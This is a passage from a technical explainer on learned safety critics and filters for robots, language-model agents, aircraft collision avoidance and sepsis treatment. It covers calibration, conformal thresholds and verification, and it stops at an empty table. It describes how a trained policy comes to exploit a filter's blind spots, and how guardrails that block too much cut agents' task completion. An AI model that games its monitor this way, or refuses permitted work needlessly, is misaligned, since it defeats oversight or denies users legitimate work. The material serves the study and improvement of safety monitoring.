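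On the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead did much better than a network that output an action directly. The planner used a learned model of the robot's movements to search for actions that keep the estimated danger low over several steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. Without relabelling, the agent rarely lifted the block. With relabelling, it needed only 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded steps to do well, but its performance dropped significantly with fewer.

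They also recorded which policy was in control when each violation happened. The table gives the share that occurred after the recovery policy had taken over.

| Task | Network as backup | Planning as backup |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

A high share means the critic usually gave a warning but the backup couldn't prevent the failure. On the surgical robot, the critic missed every failure, so a better backup would not have helped.

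Late warnings are a likely cause of the high shares. The tuned discount factors were between 0.5 and 0.85. In the maze, with a factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, a certain collision three steps ahead gives an estimate of 0.125. This is below the threshold, so the action is allowed and the backup has only two steps to act. A higher factor gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, the estimated danger spreads over so much of the maze that safe and unsafe places get similar estimates.

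### How small risks add up

Even with an exact critic, a filter can let an agent run a large total risk. Suppose a robot walks 20 steps along a cliff path. The middle of the path is safe. The edge earns more reward, but the robot falls 5 percent of the time at each step there. If the critic assumes the best continuation, it estimates the risk of a step at the edge as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, because the robot could walk in the middle from then on. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 accepts that step, and it accepts every later step at the edge for the same reason. If the robot stays at the edge for all 20 steps, its chance of falling is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

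The result is different if the critic estimates the danger under the filtered policy and the state includes the number of steps left. On the last step, the edge scores 0.05 and passes. One step earlier, it scores 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, because the robot will also walk at the edge on the last step. The filter blocks the edge, and the robot walks in the middle, which scores 0.05. The same happens at every earlier step. The robot takes only its last step at the edge, so its total risk is 5 percent.

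Discounting can bring the problem back. If a policy fails with probability *h* at every step, its discounted score is

$$\frac{\gamma h}{1 - \gamma(1-h)}$$

With SQRL's default discount factor of 0.7, a policy with a 4 percent chance of failing at each step scores 0.085. That is below the default threshold of 0.1, so the filter never blocks it, even though 98 percent of its runs fail within 100 steps.

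One remedy is to divide the allowed risk among the steps. To keep the total over 20 steps at 5 percent, each step may carry a risk of at most 0.26 percent. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' threshold, which contains the factor 1 − γ, divides the allowed risk similarly. The critic must then distinguish a risk of 0.2 percent from one of 0.4 percent, which takes a lot of data on rare failures. Another remedy is to add the remaining risk budget to the state and subtract each accepted action's score from it. The robot on the cliff path could then take one step at the edge, at any time, and would have to take the other 19 in the middle.

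### How training finds the filter's mistakes

The share of accepted actions that are dangerous depends on which actions the policy proposes, and training changes those proposals. Suppose a filter accepts every safe proposal and misses 5 percent of the dangerous ones. Early in training, 100 of every 1,000 proposals are dangerous. The filter accepts 5 of them along with 900 safe ones, so 0.6 percent of the accepted actions are dangerous. Later, the policy has learned that risky routes are faster, and 500 of every 1,000 proposals are dangerous. The same filter now accepts 25 of them along with 500 safe ones, so 4.8 percent of the accepted actions are dangerous.

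In practice the miss rate usually rises too. Suppose there are 20 dangerous shortcuts and the critic underestimates the danger of one. While the policy tries all of them equally often, the filter misses 5 percent of dangerous proposals. But the filter blocks the other 19, so the policy learns to propose the one that still earns reward, and the filter then misses every dangerous proposal. Relabelling speeds this up because it teaches the task policy which proposals pass. A Lagrange multiplier does so even more directly, by rewarding the policy for low estimates. Only accidents on the underestimated shortcut can correct the critic, and if that shortcut causes an accident 10 percent of the time, the first accident takes ten attempts on average.

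Drawing new candidates until one passes has a similar effect within a single decision. Suppose every available action is dangerous, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly passing the filter. The chance that at least one passes is 64 percent with 20 draws and 99.4 percent with 100, the maximum in the algorithm of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. The true figures should be lower, because a network gives similar actions similar scores, which makes its errors less independent. Switching to a backup policy after the first refusal, as Recovery RL does, avoids the repeated draws.

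### Danger values for language models and software agents

Since 2025, several groups have trained danger estimates for language models, as Einbinder and colleagues did for their token filter. Of these, the method in *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) is the most similar to a deep Q-network. A language model outputs one number for each possible next token. Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to make these numbers Q-values for the worst future margin, using Double DQN with a replay buffer and a target network. The resulting system, ReGuard, checks another model's proposal. If the proposal's value is zero or below, ReGuard replaces it by choosing the tokens with the highest values.

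The training needed two adjustments for language. An answer may take many tokens, but the world changes only when the answer is complete. Only the last token therefore receives a new margin, and no discounting is applied between the tokens of one answer. To prevent gibberish, ReGuard chooses only among the tokens that make up 90 percent of the original model's probability.

In the main test, a simulated car moves at a constant speed in an area with two obstacles. The model reads a text description of the scene and steers left, right or straight ahead. The table compares ReGuard, driving by itself, with three alternatives.

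| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network given the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same language model, trained on another model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no training on the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard was less reliable as a monitor. It accepted 99 percent of the actions after which its own driving kept the car safe, but also 44 percent of those after which its driving failed. Pandya and colleagues explain that the value overestimates ReGuard's ability to recover. The training target assumes the best possible continuation, which ReGuard doesn't always find. With these error rates, 4.7 percent of the accepted actions would be dangerous if a tenth of all proposed actions were, and 31 percent if half were.

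The researchers then used the same ReGuard, without retraining, to protect three language models of increasing size, and it gave the highest success rate with each. A competing monitor, trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, responded to danger by stopping. Its failure rate was lower, but only because stopping ended the simulation. The researchers also paired this monitor with a backup driver that reached the goal 81.9 percent of the time by itself. The success rate barely improved, because the monitor's short training horizon meant that it raised the alarm too late to steer away.

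ReGuard also kept a shopping agent's cart under a $50 budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the untrained model. In a third test, it gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, whose failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent, though the researchers had put the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 for shopping. It also requires a simulator that shows the consequences of actions, which most office or web tasks lack.

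Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, estimate whether a response will become offensive before the model has finished writing it. After each token, a small network reads the language model's internal state and predicts the worst margin that a classifier of offensive language will give at any point in the rest of the response. For Llama 2 7B, the network flagged 98 percent of the responses that turned out offensive and 25 percent of the harmless ones. On one of their test sets, 14 percent of this model's responses were offensive, and at that rate about three out of five alarms would be false. Across the five models they studied, the network typically flagged offensive responses 7 to 10 tokens ahead.

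When the value falls below a threshold, their program tries small random changes to the internal state and keeps the one with the highest value. On prompts that had produced offensive responses, 54 to 85 percent of the new responses were acceptable, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 48 percent for two earlier methods. But the classifier that supplied the margins also judged the results, so text that the classifier wrongly accepts counts as a success. The new responses also fitted their prompts less well. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses a critic to search for safe continuations instead. When no candidate passes, its program rules out the tokens that failed and searches again, so it has the problem of repeated draws.

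*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) replaces the network with a table for agents that use software tools. Such an agent can leak data through steps that each look harmless, such as reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing it. The method sorts the agent's situation into five levels, from safe to violated, according to the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The table records how often agents moved from one level to another in 285 runs. Multiplying the table by itself *h* times gives the chance of a violation within *h* steps. The horizon has to be finite because the recorded exposure never goes down, and without a time limit the chance of a violation is 1 from every level.

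In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with 4 false alarms in 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 and raised 13 false alarms. But the kind of task explains most of this accuracy. Across all 357 runs, every communication task and 80 percent of the data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3 to 4 percent of the technical ones. A rule that flagged exactly the communication and data-handling runs would catch 97 percent of the violations with 12 percent false alarms, about the same as the monitor. The labels also don't depend on the content of emails, so a properly anonymised summary can count as a leak. *ProbGuard* (2025) likewise learns a table of transitions from recorded runs and intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe drops below a threshold.

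*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail that blocks an agent's actions because of predicted harm. The predictions come from a language model's description of the likely consequences rather than a trained Q-value, but the guardrail uses them as a filter in the same way. In digital office tasks, blocking raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100 but lowered one agent's task completion by 8 points. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three. Blocking used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks and three times as many in the household tasks.

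The researchers also replaced the predictions with false ones. Inverting the predictions raised one agent's safety score in the office tasks from 85.1 to 90.1 but lowered its task completion from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion rate. In another variant, they first ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment so that the guardrail could check its real result. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with the predictions, because agents still broke rules in later steps.

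## Checking the estimate before relying on it

A low training loss is weak evidence that a danger estimate is right, because most of the training targets come from the network itself. A reviewer needs evidence from outside the training loop, most directly a count of how often actions with a given estimate lead to failure.

### Estimated and observed failure rates

With a simulator, the count takes four steps.

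1. Start a run in a state that the agent meets in use, and take the action that its policy proposes there.
2. Continue with the policy that the estimate assumes, and record whether the run fails.
3. Repeat this for many states, and sort the runs into bins by the estimate for the first action.
4. In each bin, compare the average estimate with the share of runs that failed.

If the two numbers agree in every bin, the estimate has good *calibration*. Suppose 10,000 runs give this result:

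| Estimated danger | Runs | Average estimate | Failed runs | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 6,000 | 0.4% | 30 | 0.5% |
| 1% to 5% | 3,000 | 3% | 240 | 8% |
| 5% to 20% | 800 | 10% | 200 | 25% |
| above 20% | 200 | 50% | 160 | 80% |

A filter with a limit of 5 percent accepts every action in the first two rows. The operator expects those actions to fail at most 5 percent of the time, but the ones in the second row fail 8 percent of the time.

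A ranking score would not reveal this, because it depends only on the order of the estimates. The usual ranking score, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen safe run. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The runs in the table score about 0.87 if runs in the same row count as ties. If the network's estimates were all ten times smaller, the score would still be 0.87, but the filter would accept at least 9,800 of the 10,000 actions, including at least 470 of the 630 that failed.

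Each bin needs enough runs to distinguish a wrong estimate from chance. With 3,000 runs, the observed rate in the second row is accurate to about one percentage point, so chance can't explain the gap between 3 and 8 percent. With 50 runs, even if the estimate of 3 percent were correct, the observed rate would be 8 percent or more about 6 percent of the time. Each run should also be counted only once. If a run that ends in a fall contributed all of its 100 steps, one accident would count as 100 failures.

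If the critic uses a discount factor, a failure after *n* steps should count as γⁿ rather than 1, or a correct critic will appear to underestimate. Bins also reveal errors that cancel out in an overall average, which Gao and colleagues used to measure bias.

Two kinds of estimate are harder to test. The first assumes the best possible continuation, which nobody may know how to carry out, so the reviewer can only run the best policy available. If that policy fails less often than estimated, the estimate is too high. If it fails more often, either the estimate is too low or the policy is poor. The second is any estimate above the filter's threshold. The filter refuses those actions once it is running, so the operating records can show that accepted actions are too dangerous but not that refused actions would have been harmless. Testing estimates above the threshold requires a simulator or deliberate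 trials.

### Misses and needless refusals

With a limit of 5 percent, the filter in the example accepts 270 of the 630 actions that led to failure, a miss rate of 43 percent. It refuses 640 of the 9,370 that ended safely, or 7 percent. Its overall accuracy is 90.9 percent. Accepting every action would score 93.7 percent, because most actions are harmless.

A reviewer should ask for the miss rate and the refusal rate separately. In hospital data, these correspond to the share of deaths the network failed to flag and the share of survivors it flagged by mistake.

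When outcomes depend on chance, a filter can be right to refuse an action that ended safely. Actions in the third row ended safely three times out of four, but a filter with a 5 percent limit on failures is right to refuse them. To find the needless refusals, the reviewer has to repeat each refused action from the same state many times and check whether it fails less often than the limit allows.

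### How many failure-free runs a low rate requires

Suppose a robot has completed N runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* runs falls to 5 percent when *pN* is about 3. A failure rate above about 3/*N* would therefore produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. So if *N* runs produce no failures, the "rule of three" puts the failure rate at no more than about 3/*N*, with 95 percent confidence.

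| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails at most once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. At a minute each, that is about three weeks of continuous operation. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. Many robot experiments have 15 to 50 runs per method, which is enough to show that a filter helps but not that it is safe.

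Testing mainly in risky situations can reduce the number of runs needed. If failures happen only at a slippery corner, and the robot reaches that corner in one run out of 100, an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a rate of 1 in 100 at the corner, so 300 failure-free runs at the corner are enough. But this depends on knowing that nothing goes wrong elsewhere. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, so 30,000 runs from one starting position are evidence about that position only.

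### Setting the threshold from held-out dangerous actions

When the estimates are badly calibrated, engineers can leave them as they are and choose the filter's threshold from data. *Conformal calibration* does this with *n* dangerous actions not used in training. For a permitted miss rate δ, the engineers multiply δ by *n* + 1, round down to a whole number *k*, and set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest estimate among those actions. The filter refuses every action whose estimate is at or above the threshold.

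With 99 held-out dangerous actions and a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, *k* is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If the five lowest scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the threshold is 0.08. Suppose a new dangerous action is added to the 99. If all 100 come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The filter misses it only if it is among the five lowest, which has a 5 in 100 chance.

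The score doesn't have to be a probability, so the argument also applies to a critic whose outputs are all ten times too small. But it only works with at least 1/δ − 1 dangerous examples, which is 19 for a miss rate δ of 5 percent and 9,999 for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, about one set in ten gives a threshold that misses more than 8 percent of dangerous proposals. The guarantee also averages over kinds of danger, so the filter may catch nearly all the common dangers and miss many of a rare kind. It doesn't limit needless refusals or the number of misses in a whole run. If a run contains ten dangerous proposals and the filter misses each with an independent probability of 5 percent, it has a 40 percent chance of missing at least one.

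The calibration actions and the new one must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. A change of policy breaks this. As in the example of the 20 dangerous shortcuts, the policy learns during training to propose the actions that the filter wrongly accepts, so the miss rate can climb from 5 percent towards 100. A change in the environment, such as worn brakes, also breaks exchangeability, because the calibration set contains no examples of the actions that have become dangerous. Retraining the critic changes the scores. After any of these changes, the engineers need a new set of dangerous actions, collected under the new conditions.

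Steps within one run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it. Seo and colleagues therefore used one score per run to calibrate UNISafe, their filter that treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Their guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar step for an unfamiliar one, but not how many unfamiliar steps it misses, because nobody can collect examples of those in advance.

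It also matters which number the guarantee covers. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the measure of similarity between the present scene and a picture of the forbidden outcome, but their filter applies the same threshold to a learned value function that predicts future similarity. They note that the guarantee doesn't cover this function's errors, which they assume are small.

### When the filter cannot tell safe from dangerous

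Conformal calibration limits how often a filter misses unsafe actions, even if its score is useless. A random score would meet the 5 percent limit by refusing about 95 percent of all actions, safe and unsafe alike. A filter can therefore have a valid guarantee and still be too cautious to use.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much of this caution arises because a world model's encoder gives a safe scene and a dangerous one the same latent state. The encoder is trained to keep whatever helps predict the next latent state, so it may discard information about an obstacle.

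Continuous values rarely match exactly, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe records whose cell also contains a dangerous one. Suppose cell A holds 50 safe records, cell B holds 30 safe records and 1 dangerous one, and cell C holds 20 safe records and 40 dangerous ones. Half of the 100 safe records are in B or C, so the overlap is 50 percent.

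They prove that this share is a lower limit on refusals of safe records. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous records must refuse every cell that contains one. It therefore also refuses all the safe records in those cells, which are the ones the overlap counts. The limit is exact because a filter can reach it by refusing those cells and no others.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells and the amount of data, since a single dangerous record is enough to make a whole cell count as dangerous. It is useful for comparing latent states under the same conditions but means little by itself. A trained classifier can separate records within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap implies.

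Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of building a filter for a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. A block stands at a random place in the maze and appears only in the camera images. Each action is a series of five pushes, and when the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data were 3,000 episodes of random actions, about 17 percent of which were dangerous actions.

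In the first design, a classifier learns from the latent state of an ordinary world model. In the second, the safety labels also help train the world model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate encoder that learns only from the safety labels. Each filter's conformal threshold was calibrated on one dangerous action from each of 598 held-out episodes, with a permitted miss rate of 2 percent.

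| | Ordinary world model | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

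All three filters kept to the permitted miss rate, within the margin of error. But the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15 percent of the actions that were dangerous only because of the block. The overall rate hid this because the walls caused most of the danger. To confirm the cause, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. The filter with the separate encoder accepted the safe action and refused the dangerous one in 86 percent of the pairs.

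Without a filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, and 48 percent of all episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder therefore prevented most of the collisions without reducing the number of goals reached, whereas the other two filters kept the planner from reaching most goals. Those two had fewer collisions than the separate encoder, so the separate encoder is the better design only if reaching the goal matters. The 2 percent limit doesn't apply to the collisions, because the calibration used random actions rather than the planner's. The separate encoder also had a different architecture from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on safety labels alone. The test used only one simulated maze.

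The filter's design matters most when the permitted miss rate is low. At a permitted rate of 0.2 percent, the filter with the separate encoder refused 28 percent of the safe actions, while the other two refused about two thirds. At a permitted rate of 20 percent, all three refused about 4 percent.

### Proving properties of a network: ACAS Xu

The tests described so far each use a finite number of examples. *Formal verification* either proves that a statement holds for every input in a region or finds an input that violates it. The standard test case for this method is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Every second, it selects either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

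The original system stores its estimates in a table. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes how engineers model an encounter as a Markov decision process and solve it by dynamic programming, which applies the Bellman equation to every state of a known model. The table covers seven variables, such as distance, speed and the previous advice. It has 120 million grid points with five numbers each and takes up over 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified aircraft computers.

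Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced the table with neural networks about a thousandth of its size. When trained with ordinary squared error, the network agreed with the table on only 72 to 74 percent of the states where the table advised a turn. Its scores were accurate, but the best and second-best advice often had nearly equal scores, so small errors changed their order. A loss that penalised such reversals more heavily raised agreement to between 90 and 94 percent.

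Unlike networks trained by Q-learning from experience, the ACAS Xu networks learn from a finished table, so their targets never move and no state or action is missing. Training them therefore avoids the errors that come from bootstrapping, choosing the lowest estimate and untried actions. A reviewer can also compare the network with the table at every grid point, which isn't possible for a safety critic trained on experience. The table and the networks still share any error in the model of how aircraft fly.

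Julian and colleagues checked the final networks in 10 million simulated encounters. The networks had about 1,450 near-collisions and the table about 1,470, a difference that chance could explain. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Reluplex* (2017) that simulation can't rule out faulty advice between the tested points.

The program Reluplex checks a statement about a network by searching for an input that violates it. Each of the 45 networks has 300 hidden units. A unit is active if its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on, and otherwise it outputs 0. If it were known which units were active, the network would be a set of linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive, so Reluplex at first ignores the on-off rule and then repairs the units that violate it one at a time. It considers both cases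 for a unit only if repeated repairs fail. After it had considered both cases for about a tenth of the units, the limits it had calculated on the units' values often determined whether each of the others was active.

Katz and colleagues checked ten statements about the advice. The table lists seven. The other three, each about one network, were all true.

| Statement | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
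|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | proved |
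| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted |

The last refutation exposed a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the other 35 refutations acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so in those cases the statement poorly described what the designers wanted. The proofs were slow, and the 41 for the first statement took 110 hours in total.

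Verification is now much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs answered all 186 questions about the ten ACAS Xu statements, each within a limit of 116 seconds. They proved 139 and refuted 47. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same questions and time limit. But verification programs can be wrong. In 2026, the organisers penalised three other programs for 50 answers to the ACAS Xu questions that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 46 of them from an early prototype. Larger networks are still difficult to verify. The best program answered 38 of 60 deliberately hard questions about image classifiers.

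*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower limits on the probability of a violation, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't provide, and tests its method on the ACAS Xu networks.

The competition also includes a case closer to a safety critic. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, trained networks to estimate the worst future margin and used verification to find and correct their mistakes. They succeeded on nine control tasks. The verifier has to prove that no state the network rates as safe is already a failure, and that every state rated safe leads to another one rated safe. If both conditions hold, the system can't fail from any state rated safe. In 2026, three programs answered all 12 questions of this kind and proved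 that the conditions held in six. But the tasks have only two to six state variables, and the proofs use a model of how the system moves, while a robot that uses a camera has thousands of inputs and no exact model.

### From single answers to whole flights

Correct advice at each moment doesn't guarantee a safe flight, since danger depends on the whole sequence of advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore checked the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They made the task easier by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier situations in which the networks' advice would lead there. If this search reaches a situation where the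 aircraft are still out of range of each other, it has found a complete path to a near-collision. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed each path with the original networks.

The program usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one collision, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its way, but the networks turn the aircraft back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounded inputs, and only for restricted speeds. One proof covers an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another covers only an aircraft flying at exactly 200 and an intruder at exactly 185. The networks were designed for aircraft speeds from 100 to 1,200.

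Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights, averaging 0.07 collisions per batch. A reviewer who ran a single batch would most likely see none. The rule of three would then correctly give a rate of at most 1 in 500,000, but the reviewer would not learn that the collisions exist or what causes them.

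Where a complete table of correct answers exists, engineers don't have to rely on the network's accuracy at the points in the table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run the network at every grid point of a simplified collision-avoidance table and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the program checks this list first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. In their best designs the network was right for at least 97 percent of the data, so the list was short. The horizontal version of the system shrank almost a thousandfold and still matched the table at every grid point. The method doesn't check the network between grid points, and it can't be used for a critic trained on experience, because nobody has the correct answers.

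## A complete case: flagging dangerous treatments in intensive care

Hospitals have records of what doctors did and which patients died, but no table of correct treatments to compare a network with. Fatemi and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on such records to estimate danger for patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids, which restore blood volume, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Both can cause harm, and the right dose for a particular patient is often unclear.

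Finding the best dose would require knowing the outcome of every possible dose, but the records cover only the doses that doctors chose. Showing that one dose is dangerous takes less evidence, because enough similar patients may have received it and died. The networks therefore flag treatments to avoid, and the doctor chooses among the rest.

### Dead ends and rescue states

A dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, and a patient can enter one long before dying. In MIT EECS's article for general readers, *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, researcher Taylor Killian compares this to turning onto a dead-end road, where the driver is in the dead end from the moment of the turn.

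The opposite of a dead end, where no treatment can save the patient, is a *rescue state*, where recovery is certain if the doctor picks a right treatment at every step. A patient in a rescue state can still die after a wrong treatment. Many patients are in neither kind of state, because their outcome also depends on chance.

Fatemi and colleagues first tried the idea in LifeGate, a small grid world whose dead ends they had laid out themselves. An agent sees only its own position and has to reach a life gate without touching a death gate. In the dead-end zone, whatever action the agent takes, it drifts towards a death gate 70 percent of the time and otherwise stays put. It may spend many steps there before reaching the gate. Although the researchers stopped Q-learning before it had fully converged, a cut-off at an estimated danger of 0.7 separated the dead ends from the other squares with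 only a few errors.

### Two networks for one probability

The D-network learns from a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step. The R-network learns from a reward of +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Both use a discount factor of 1, which is safe because hospital stays end and the undiscounted equation therefore has no wrong solutions. The D-network's average total reward is then the negative of the chance of death.

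Because danger is a negative reward here, the ordinary maximum in Q-learning picks the least dangerous next treatment. The estimate thus assumes the best possible continuation. Fatemi and colleagues proved that the exact value splits into three probabilities:

$$-Q_D(s,a) = F_D(s,a) + P_D(s,a) + M_D(s,a)$$

F_D is the chance that the patient dies at the next step, P_D is the chance that the treatment leads to a dead end, and M_D is the chance that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best possible care. Suppose a treatment kills 2 percent of patients at once and sends 18 percent into a dead end. The other 80 percent reach states where one patient in ten dies even with the best care. The three terms add up to 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 28 percent. This is the minimum probability of death after the treatment, because mistakes in later care would raise it.

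The same number limits how often a doctor or a program should choose the treatment. The researchers call a policy *secure* if it meets this condition: when a treatment leads to death or a dead end with a probability of at least λ, the policy chooses it with a probability of at most 1 − λ. Any policy that obeys

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

is secure. In the example, the cap is 1 − 0.28, or 72 percent. Security alone would allow 80 percent, since the immediate death and the dead end add up to 20 percent. The cap is stricter because it also counts M_D. A treatment that always leads to a dead end has a value of −1 and a cap of 0.

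The cap is loose for less extreme treatments. If a treatment leads to a dead end half the time, a secure policy may still choose it half the time, so one decision in four can end in a dead end even when every alternative is harmless. The caps can also be impossible to satisfy together. If each of 25 treatments has a value of −0.97, each cap is 3 percent and the caps add up to 75 percent, but the probabilities of choosing the treatments must add up to 100 percent. In the hospital study, the researchers used the values only to raise flags and didn't restrict anyone's choices.

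The theorem is useful for flagging treatments because it shows that a threshold exists. Every treatment in a dead end has a value of exactly −1, and every treatment that does not lead to certain death or a dead end has a value above −1 by at least some fixed margin. The theorem doesn't give the size of this margin.

The R-network is a check on the D-network. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, the highest possible chance of recovery is 1 minus the lowest possible chance of death, so with exact values Q_R = 1 + Q_D. The two trained networks will make somewhat different errors, so requiring both to flag a treatment makes a false alarm less likely. Their errors are not independent, though, because both learn from the same patients.

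### From patient records to a flag

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Fatemi and colleagues selected 19,611 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The researchers averaged each of 44 measurements, such as heart rate and lactate, over four-hour steps. They divided the doses of fluids and of vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible treatments. They used three quarters of the patients for training and 5 percent for validation. The test set had 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

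A four-hour average does not show whether a patient is getting better or worse. A separate recurrent network therefore compresses the measurements up to the present and the previous treatment into 64 numbers. It is trained to predict the next measurements, without using data on who died. The D- and R-networks take these 64 numbers as the state. Each has one hidden layer and 25 outputs.

Both networks were trained with Double DQN on batches of 64 records, 62 drawn at random from all the data and 2 from a buffer that held only the last step of each patient who died. If stays last 12 steps on average, deaths are about five times as common in these batches as in the data. The paper describes no correction for this oversampling in the loss, and without one the estimated danger is too high. Minimisation bias lowers the estimates, and Double DQN only reduces that bias. The outputs are therefore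 better read as scores than as probabilities of death.

In theory, a state is a dead end if even its best treatment has a value of −1. But the highest of the 25 estimates may belong to a dose that doctors hardly ever gave to such patients, and if that estimate is too high, it would hide a dead end. The researchers therefore used the median of the 25 values. A state raises a red flag if its median is at or below −0.25 in the D-network and at or below 0.75 in the R-network. For a yellow flag, the limits are −0.15 and 0.85. The researchers chose the red limits to keep both misses and false alarms low. They also apply the same red and yellow limits to the value of the treatment a patient actually received.

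A red flag therefore doesn't prove that a state is a dead end. The network may estimate a danger of only 25 percent, whereas the theorem requires 100 percent. A state with 13 dangerous treatments and 12 safe ones can also raise the flag, even though it is not a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as exact dead ends.

### What the networks flagged

The table gives the share of test patients with a red flag at various times, measured in hours before the last entry in the patient's record. For patients who died, that entry can be hours or days before death.

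| Hours before the last entry | Treatment flagged, patient died | Treatment flagged, patient survived | State flagged, patient died | State flagged, patient survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
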